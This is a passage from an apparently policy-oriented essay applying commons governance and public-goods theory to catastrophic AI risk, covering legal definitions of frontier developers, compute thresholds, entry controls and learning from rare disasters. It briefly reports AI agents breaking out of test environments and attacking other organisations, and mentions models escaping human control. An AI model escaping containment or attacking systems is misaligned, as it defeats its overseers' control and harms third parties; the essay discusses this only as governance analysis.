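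The prize for being first is smaller than it looks if followers can copy a new capability within weeks, or if customers can easily switch suppliers. Calling that prize a private good describes the companies' motive but leaves out the danger. Companies compete for private goods all the time, mostly without endangering bystanders. The danger arises when pursuing a private good produces a public bad. Hardin's herder was in a similar position, since he gained from each animal he added while the overgrazing harmed everyone who shared the pasture.

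### AI assets and AI hazards

Much writing on "AI commons" has little to do with catastrophic risk, because it concerns things people want to share. Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts these assets into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including evaluation methods) and energy. It then uses Ostrom's eight principles to classify the organisations that look after them. Its examples include cooperatives whose members control their pooled data, publicly funded computing centres, and BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model using publicly granted supercomputer time.

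One objection is that copying a dataset does not use it up. Garrido-Merchán replies, following later work by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom, that hosting the data, documenting it and defending its licence still take limited money and labour. The argument is reasonable for a data cooperative. It concerns the upkeep of a useful resource, and so do the failures he worries about, such as free-riding, a shortage of computing power and companies that falsely describe their models as open. He comes closest to a shared hazard when he treats the energy use and carbon emissions of computing as a commons problem.

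Other authors classify the models themselves. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) treats large language models as "quasi-public goods" and builds an index of how public they are. United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) considers how open an AI system must be, and what licence it needs, to count as a digital public good.

Wider access is usually a sign of success for a shared asset, but it can be the source of the problem when what is shared is a hazard. A model whose weights anyone can download may be both. It is an asset that a student in Nairobi can use without taking anything from a student in Oslo. But if it can also help somebody build a biological weapon, every download gives another person access to that help, and the developer can't recall the copies. A rule that serves the asset well, such as free access for all, may therefore make the hazard worse.

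Hausenloy and Dennis's phrase for the commons covers both benefiting from AI and avoiding disaster. Stern's term "risk commons" refers only to the hazard, which is the sense that matters for catastrophic risk. A well-run data cooperative is good evidence that people can share data, but it provides little evidence about whether competing companies can restrain one another.

### Sum, best effort and weakest link

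Public goods can present very different problems, depending on how individual efforts combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this with a low island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section of wall, so whether the whole island stays dry depends on the landowner who builds least. Other public goods depend on the total effort, and some on the single best effort.

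The economist Todd Sandler, who has developed the idea in *Strategic Aspects of Difficult Global Challenges* and elsewhere, lists eight variants in 2023 slides for the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). In his "weaker link" variant, the smallest contribution has the greatest effect, but larger ones also count. Barrett uses five categories in his book *Why Cooperate?*, and AI Impacts reproduces them.

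| Category | What the supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or a group | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
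| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, though enough countries have to join |

AI Impacts classed the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI as a best-effort problem, because a solution found in one place could be used everywhere. It classed a promise not to seize AI's benefits for one country as mutual restraint. It was writing about a future in which governments lead AI development. In late 2026 companies lead it, and the restraint that matters most for catastrophic risk is their willingness to hold back a model they can't make safe.

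A solution helps only if developers use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. If so, finding a method may be a best-effort problem, but applying it is closer to a weakest-link one. More research funding would do little about a developer that doesn't apply the methods others have already found.

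Weakest-link problems can be fairly easy to solve if everyone wants the same thing. A landowner who skimps on the sea wall floods his own house along with the others, so he has little to gain from leaving the job to his neighbours. Cooperation becomes harder when one of them can't afford the wall or thinks the sea will never rise that high. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated is in a similar position, and it also saves time and money by skimping on safety.

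Honest mistakes add to the problem. Angle compares it to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the object is worth. Similarly, the group most likely to use a risky technology first is the one that underestimates the danger. Suppose five companies independently assess a type of model that is in fact too dangerous to release, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%.

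### Five developers

Now suppose that five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all five avoid one is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, so the joint risk is

1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 4.9%.

If one of the developers is careless and carries a 10% risk, the joint risk rises to

1 − 0.9 × 0.99<sup>4</sup> ≈ 13.5%.

The other four developers can't do much to lower the joint risk. Even if they became perfectly safe or shut down, it would still be 10% a year. If the careless developer came down to 1% like the rest, the joint risk would fall to 4.9% a year. Over ten years, the joint risk is roughly 40% with five careful developers and 77% with four careful developers and one careless one.

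Sandler's "weaker link" describes this problem better than "weakest link", because every developer's risk adds to the joint risk. When the individual risks are small and independent, the joint risk is close to their sum, which is 5% in the first case and 14% in the second. In the second case, cutting a careful developer's risk from 1% to zero lowers the joint risk by about 0.9 percentage points, and cutting the careless developer's risk from 10% to 9% lowers it by almost 1. A one-point cut therefore lowers the joint risk by nearly the same amount whichever developer makes it. The careless developer matters more because it has ten points to remove and the others have one each. Adding a sixth developer at 1% to the first case would raise the joint risk to 5.9%, so the number of developers matters as well as their care.

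Treating developers' failures as independent is a strong assumption, because developers use similar training methods and may rely on the same safety techniques. A flaw in one company's model could therefore turn up in the others. If failures were fully correlated, a safer developer would fail only when the riskier ones also failed, and the chance of at least one failure would equal the riskiest developer's chance of failing.

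| Yearly risks | Joint risk if independent | Joint risk if fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers at 1% | 4.9% | 1% |
| One at 10%, four at 1% | 13.5% | 10% |
| One at 10%, four at zero | 10% | 10% |

Full correlation turns this into a true weakest-link problem, because extra care by the four safer developers changes nothing. It lowers the joint risk in the first two rows, but it also makes failures happen together. With five independent developers at 1%, the chance of two or more catastrophes in the same year is about 0.1%. With full correlation, that chance is 1%, and all five fail at once, which would be much harder for the rest of the world to cope with.

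The developers may also affect one another's risk. If competition with the careless company led the other four to rush and double their risk to 2% each, the joint risk would reach 17%. A careful developer with a very capable model might instead reduce the risk by helping to block attacks from a careless developer's model, for instance by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities first. The 10% floor holds only if the careful developers can do nothing except avoid causing harm themselves. Such defence would be partly a best-effort good, and is probably more realistic against cyberattacks than against a pandemic or a model that has escaped human control.

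### What the labels imply for Ostrom's principles

If catastrophic risk were a common-pool resource, all eight principles would apply much as they do in a fishery. Developers would agree on a total amount of risk, divide it and monitor one another's shares. Regulators can't count units of risk, but they could cap something that tends to accompany it, such as very large training runs, which would give developers a total to divide. Hausenloy and Dennis note that any such measure has a weakness, because better algorithms may let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

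Boundaries and limits on use would be a mistake for published safety research, because using it doesn't deplete it and every additional user may make the world a little safer. The relevant principle on Ostrom's list is that benefits should be proportional to contributions, which helps keep people contributing. This matters less if one rich company or state is willing to pay for the research. Ostrom's boundaries are useful for research that would also help an attacker, which is better suited to a club that can restrict membership and require members to contribute their own findings.

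The advantage of being first is harder to share, because companies can't take turns at it as the crews at Alanya did with the best fishing spots. A rule can instead slow all the companies by a similar amount, so that none falls behind by being cautious. Each company then needs assurance that the others are complying, which monitoring gave Ostrom's irrigators.

The catastrophe is a public bad, and the least careful developer has the largest influence on whether it happens. It has no stock of fish or water to draw a boundary around, but the boundary around the participants matters more than it does in a fishery. A fish stock can survive a few poachers, but in the example above a single careless developer outside the agreement adds more risk than the four members combined. Monitoring and sanctions therefore have to apply to that developer even if it hasn't agreed to them, so self-governance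 is likely to need help from a state. Such a group also can't be as tolerant as the villagers of Yamanaka were towards people who stole wood.

Angle contrasts a commons, which can survive a few defectors, with a "wildfire", which needs only one dropped match. It suggests recovering some of the commons' tolerance by dividing the path to a dangerous technology into smaller steps and increasing the scrutiny at each one. For AI, the steps might be a training run above a certain size, permission for the model to act on the internet, and public release. A company that broke a rule at an early step would not yet have caused a catastrophe, so the others could respond, and penalties could start small and rise, as Ostrom recommended. Angle warns that small breaches need a vigorous response, because otherwise an actor can reach the catastrophe one step at a time. The method also works only where the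 groups are few and their programmes are too large to hide. Frontier developers are few enough, but others cannot tell from the size of a training run what the finished model can do.

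## Who counts as a frontier developer and who can keep others out

Ostrom's first principle is that both the users and the resource need boundaries, because people limit their own use only if outsiders can't take what they leave.

Fishing crews can gain from holding back even if outsiders take some of the fish they leave. Suppose the crews in a bay can catch fish worth 20 this year, or let them breed and catch fish worth 30 next year. If nobody else fishes there, waiting leaves the crews 10 better off. If outsiders take a share *s* of next year's fish, the crews get 30(1 − *s*), so waiting is better only if *s* is below one third. Above that, even crews that trust one another completely are better off fishing now.

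A company that holds back a model to make it safer similarly gives up sales while it waits, and if an outsider releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the public is no safer. Companies that want to hold back together therefore need to know whom their agreement must include and need a way to stop or slow everyone else.

For AI, the closest equivalent to the boundary of a shared resource is a legal definition of the models that the rules cover. Most laws also use that definition to determine who the users are, since they call anyone who trains a frontier model a frontier developer.

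### Tests based on computing power and revenue

Most of these definitions rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is an attractive measure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, because for a given type of model it is strongly correlated with capability and is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

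The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but only a "large" one must write a safety framework. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, a developer is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

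Illinois has since adopted the same two tests in its SB 315, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. New York reached a similar position only after amending its RAISE Act. The legislature's first version applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on training compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its definition of a frontier model also uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

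Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

A revenue test identifies companies that can afford the paperwork, but a company can build a dangerous model before it earns much. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will pass $500 million in 2028, and Z.ai would first count as large in 2029 if it had also trained a model above the compute threshold.

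The compute threshold also misses important models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, publishes estimates of training compute alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Some compute estimates are rough, and it labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative".

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | ECI score | Above 10<sup>25</sup> (EU)? | Above 10<sup>26</sup> (US states)? |
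|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146.5 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148.2 | No | No |

If these figures are about right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 was not a frontier model under California's definition. Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with roughly 1/86 of the compute, and it falls below both thresholds.

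### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law should apply to companies based on what they spend. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending would cover a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell, which a revenue test would miss.

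Part of their case is that training compute no longer explains enough of what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Reasoning models also improve when they have more time to think, and a limit on training compute does not count the compute they use while answering.

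Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that any compute test has to answer. If one model writes the training data for another, do the operations that produced the data count? How should operations be counted when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy? If a covered model invents a more efficient design, is a small model built to that design also covered? Each state could answer differently, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most convenient counting method.

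The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer would then have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring the company under the law. This is a serious problem while regulators depend on developers for most of what they know. A spending test avoids it because a company can't escape the law by running fewer safety tests.

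Regulating the company also covers risks that don't come from any one model, such as a poorly guarded research secret or an employee who sabotages internal safety systems. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one. Such a split would also be easy to notice, because perhaps only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

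The proposal's main weakness is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they don't have a very good answer. They think a law for the largest developers would still be necessary but might no longer be enough.

### Five hard cases

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, typically with less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). SB 53 counts such modifications towards its compute threshold, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount. Someone who adds 1% to another company's training compute probably doesn't meet that definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, excused the original developer from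 responsibility for a stranger's modified version and counted the stranger as a developer only if they separately met the definition. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill has no such sentence in its definition. Under either wording, a person could remove the safeguards from a powerful model without becoming a frontier developer.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student may come close to the teacher's abilities with far less compute. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They have not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. One remedy is to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. *Practical Principles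 for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports this and notes that the European Commission does too. But a company that distils a rival's closed model without permission doesn't know how much compute the rival used, and has a strong reason to hide the distillation.

Under the amended RAISE Act, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This exempts a hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters, but it would also exempt a firm that connects hundreds of copies of another developer's model into a system for breaking into computer networks. The Act still applies to the model's original developer, which can cut off the firm's access unless the firm has downloaded the weights.

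A government laboratory has no sales, so a revenue test does not fit it. The Illinois amendment limits "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A state legislature could hardly regulate the federal government, and it has even less power over a military laboratory in Beijing. Only an agreement between governments could bring such laboratories inside the boundary.

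Someone who steals a finished model's weights has not trained the model, so a test based on training compute does not apply to them. The laws focus instead on the developer whose weights could be stolen. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found some security requirement in nearly all the frameworks it examined. However, SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so the state might not learn of a theft while it could still be contained.

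### How a compute threshold decays

Suppose a capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today and better training methods cut the requirement by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it takes

10<sup>26</sup> / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>,

and it reaches a tenth of its original level after log 10 / log *r* years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of *r* that range from 3 to 60. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and asks how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. The middle row below uses an illustrative rate within his range.

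| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

The spread between the rates matters more than any single row. At the threefold rate, a legislature that revised its threshold every two years could roughly keep up. At the sixtyfold rate, even a yearly review would be too slow, because a capability that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations at one review would need under 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the next. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, since a new method may arrive suddenly.

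Efficiency gains imply that the threshold should be lowered, but the industry's growth is a reason to raise it. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be well behind the best models of their day. The threshold should therefore rise over time if the law is meant to cover only the leading companies, but fall if it is meant to cover every model that could help make a biological weapon, because that danger does not shrink when other models become more capable.

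SB 53 leans towards the first aim. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions to keep up with the frontier. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. The legislature also found that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require another law. The department can only recommend changes, whereas the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself under Article 51(3), which the Center for Data Innovation says refers explicitly to gains in efficiency.

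Compute thresholds still have some use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they impose little burden, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares thresholds based on compute, revenue and spending, and considers the choice less important than being able to change it. That is reasonable for deciding which large companies need an auditor, but less convincing for finding a small developer that nobody has heard of.

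### How far behind the outsiders are

A voluntary agreement between American developers would not cover the Chinese firms that make most of the leading open-weight models. Estimates of how far these models trail the frontier depend on what the tests measure.

- Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
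- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested skills useful for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the frontier.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The gap had briefly seemed closed when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for general text tasks on Arena, a public leaderboard. The cyber result is more informative about catastrophic risk, since a model can write answers people like without being able to hack critical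 infrastructure such as a power station.

A lag of four to eight months limits what companies can achieve by holding back. If the leading developers all agreed to withhold a dangerous capability for a year and outsiders kept their pace, an open-weight model with that capability would appear well before the year ended. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that once people download such a model, no laboratory can enforce safeguards on their copies.

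However, the outsiders might slow down if the leaders paused. If some of their progress comes from distilling the leaders' models, they would have nothing new to copy. The lag was measured while the leaders were publishing and selling their work, so it may underestimate how long followers would take to catch up during a pause. Even a few months can help if defenders use them to repair software, but they help less against a biological weapon, for which there may be no quick repair.

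### Chips, cloud services, licences and locks

Fishers can often keep strangers out because a boat has to enter the bay to take its fish. Access to frontier AI can similarly be controlled at the training stage. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett describes a scheme in which governments would track new chips, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and forbid training above a set limit.

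Existing chips are harder to control than new ones, because buyers have already spread them around the world and smugglers leave no records. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small clusters, each too small to attract attention. Once a model exists, controlling chips can't keep people from using it, because a few chips are enough to run it.

Export controls also use access to chips to keep out a rival country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, under rules that it has changed several times. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with some effect, since the Chinese models in the table above used far less compute than Grok 4. But those models performed about as well within months, so the restrictions may achieve little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting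 chips may also slow such efficiency gains, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. But an export ban gives the excluded developers no reason to follow the insiders' safety rules. If those developers are only months behind, a stable agreement will need them as members.

Cloud services are a second point of control. A developer without chips can rent them, including from a data centre in another country, so a ban on chip sales alone won't keep every developer out. The cloud company knows who pays and how much computing they use, and it can refuse a suspicious customer. It is less able to tell what the customer is training, and a customer can split the work among several providers.

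*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a licence that would allow only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems. The United States has no such statute, but it may have an informal substitute. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If that is true, the administration can keep developers out, but they don't know where the boundary lies.

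Companies have much weaker ways to keep others out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, can turn away an applicant but can't stop that applicant from training a model. The same is true of the voluntary White House accord on AI safety that six companies signed in September 2026. A company can guard its own model weights. A thief who obtains them avoids every control on chips, cloud services and licences, and Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models are about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

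### Do entry controls protect incumbents?

In a fishery, members who can keep strangers out are rewarded with the whole catch that their restraint makes possible. For AI companies, the reward for keeping others out is a market with fewer competitors, at their customers' expense. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. They may sincerely want safer competitors, but they would also gain from rules that a newcomer can't afford to follow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

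Supporters of thresholds reply that a high enough threshold leaves small firms alone. CSET observes that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a rule aimed at them automatically exempts smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same argument for their $1 billion test. The argument works for today's laws, which mostly require the largest companies to publish and report, but it weakens as training gets cheaper. If a firm with $20 million can build something catastrophic, a government must either extend the rules to small firms or leave that danger uncovered.

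How much a control favours incumbents also depends on who operates it and on what terms. A licence open to any developer that accepts inspection raises the cost of entry, but it doesn't let existing companies choose their competitors. A quota on the number of developers would limit the total risk more, but would give existing developers a lasting privilege. If a government chose a quota, it could auction the places, as Hardin suggested for national parks, so that the public received some of the value of keeping others out.

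## Local knowledge and learning when the worst has never happened

Ostrom's second principle is that the rules for what each member may do should fit local conditions. In the Swiss village of Törbel, one of her cases, a rule dating back to at least 1517 lets villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they can feed through the winter. Winter hay is limited, so the rule also limits grazing, and neighbours can check compliance by counting the cows in a barn. A distant official would have had trouble inventing such a rule. The fishers at Alanya also needed local knowledge of how far apart to set their nets and when the migrating fish change direction.

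The fishers learned this by trial and error. If a rule was bad, two nets blocked each other or a quarrel broke out, and the fishers could try another rule the next season. A mistake meant a smaller catch. The fish also behaved much the same from year to year, one of the traits Stern found in local commons, so what the fishers learned stayed true.

### What developers know

In AI, developers have the knowledge most like that of the fishers. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that developers have complete documentation of their systems, can examine them directly and know which tools the systems are connected to. Developers also see failures that outsiders never hear about. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), developers screen a model's inputs and outputs with automatic filters, re-examine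 suspicious exchanges with slower checks, and periodically search stored logs for what the filters missed.

California's SB 53 relies on local knowledge when it leaves large developers to write their own safety frameworks. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, each framework includes the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must comply with its framework, which makes the framework a locally made rule with legal force. It must also review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

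There is a good case for leaving rules about safeguards to the developers. A model that works for hours with access to a company's files needs different safeguards from one that answers questions in a browser, and the developer knows which safeguards have already failed. The developer can also correct a bad rule in days, while a legislature may need years. Companies that try different safeguards can learn from one another if they share their results.

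*Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response* supports this case with a broader argument against central planning for future disasters. The paper says that politicians and regulators were preoccupied with climate change when the coronavirus took them by surprise. It adds that business representatives at the World Economic Forum had also ranked infectious disease well below climate change earlier that year, so private organisations did no better at foreseeing the pandemic.

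### Where that knowledge runs out

A developer knows most about the models it has already run, but the next one may behave in ways that nobody designed. Sidhu and colleagues note that pre-release tests look for anticipated failures and can miss new behaviour, new kinds of attack and unexpected uses. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in 2026 and attacked other organisations. One target, in July, was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies were testing their own agents, and few organisations know more about such systems.

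No one has experienced an AI catastrophe, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes that the conditions that could trigger one remain insufficiently understood. The villagers of Törbel knew what an overgrazed pasture looked like, but a developer that decides a certain test score marks the start of catastrophic danger is making an educated guess. The developer's advantage over outsiders is much smaller on this question, and the developer still has a financial interest in guessing optimistically.

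This is a reason to divide the work. In November 2026, Governor Newsom released proposals for California, rather than the companies, to set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed independent verifiers would turn the standards into tests and have access to the models, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. Developers would still design the safeguards, but would no longer decide alone how much danger is acceptable. The state has no more experience of an AI catastrophe than the companies do, but it must answer to some of the people at risk. The proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

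### The tragedy of the uncommons

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016), a law professor at Duke University, gives that name to the neglect of rare catastrophes. Societies can overcome the ordinary tragedy of the commons, he writes, if experience teaches them to act together. His 2005 review of books by Richard Posner and Jared Diamond had explained how rare catastrophes differ. When a resource runs down, people usually notice the growing scarcity, for instance through rising prices, and institutions like those Ostrom studied can respond. A catastrophe such as an attack with an engineered pathogen may come without any such signal.

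Wiener's article emphasises three reasons why people neglect these risks:

- **Unavailability.** People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can remember an example. A flood creates demand for flood defences, but a disaster that has never happened creates no such demand.
- **Mass numbing.** People's concern does not rise in proportion to the number of victims, and may even fall as the number becomes very large.
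- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of punishment is too weak. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of what it has cost others. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, adds that companies may expect a bailout, or that the disaster may destroy the institutions that would have punished them.

Some evidence suggests that policymakers wait for disasters. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Several thought that governance was highly reactive and would improve only after a disaster of some magnitude. The group was small and recruited partly through personal contacts, and the interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, before AI became a major political subject.

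Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern. AI no longer fits this expectation neatly, as CalMatters describes growing public alarm after the 2026 hackings. Newsom, who had vetoed a bill requiring a "kill switch" in 2024, asked state agencies in September 2026 how to require one. Smaller incidents can evidently make a larger danger easier to imagine, but they can also lead people to overreact. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, finds that people often neglect such disasters beforehand and overestimate the risk of similar ones afterwards. Rules written while people are overestimating the risk may fit the last incident better than the worst possible one.

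### Why uncertainty is not the main reason for precaution

Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than the common one, that nobody knows how large a risk is. Suppose a new fishing net has a 10% chance of being harmful, and that the harm would cost a village 50 a year. Doing without the net costs 8 altogether. If the fishers can spot the damage after a year and put the net away, trying it costs them 5 on average, so they should try it. But if the first use sets off damage that lasts for 100 years whatever they do, trying it costs 500 on average and they should leave it alone. The chance of harm is the same in both cases, but in the second the fishers discover the damage too late to stop it.

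Precaution can be warranted even when a risk is precisely known, and experimenting may be fine even when a risk is very uncertain. Wiener's *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the point that the danger of irreversible harm may justify acting first and studying afterwards.

This weakens one common objection to AI safety laws. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that SB 53 makes developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of "actual, demonstrable harms" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). Waiting for a harm to be demonstrated is often sensible when people can repair it, but the largest harms would be demonstrated only by a catastrophe.

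But Wiener does not recommend precaution against everything. The lower the probability people consider, the more disasters they can imagine, and they cannot prevent them all. Precautions can also create new dangers. For example, a long pause by careful AI developers could let a careless one take the lead, or delay tools that would help stop a pandemic. A society that allows fewer experiments also has fewer mistakes to learn from. This last objection is strongest for small, reversible experiments, which Wiener's argument also gives the least reason to forbid.

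### Ten quiet years

If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, many people will take this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It would be evidence, but surprisingly weak evidence. Suppose the yearly risk is either 2% or 0.1%, and someone thinks the two equally likely. The chance of ten quiet years is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%, if the higher figure is right, and 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 99%, if the lower one is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lower figure is right rises from 50% to

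0.99 / (0.99 + 0.82) ≈ 55%.

The odds have moved only to about 55 to 45, although one risk is twenty times the other. Someone who started out 90% sure of the higher risk would still be 88% sure.

| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this if the yearly risk is 2% | Chance of this if the yearly risk is 0.1% | Probability that the lower risk is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99% | 55% |
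| 50 | 36% | 95% | 72% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% | 87% |
| 150 | 5% | 86% | 95% |

Reaching 95% confidence takes about 150 years, and if the higher risk were the true one, a catastrophe would almost certainly have happened by then.

Fishers learn much faster because they have many more chances to see what goes wrong. If 37 boats each go out 200 days a season, they make 7,400 trips. They would have about 148 tangled nets if the risk per trip were 2% and about seven if it were 0.1%, so one season is enough to tell the two rates apart.

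The calculation also gives the quiet years too much weight, because it assumes that the risk stays the same. Developers keep building more capable models, so a quiet year with an older model may be weak evidence that a newer one is safe. Ten safe years with chatbots, for example, would not show that systems able to run a laboratory are safe.

### When a near miss is informative

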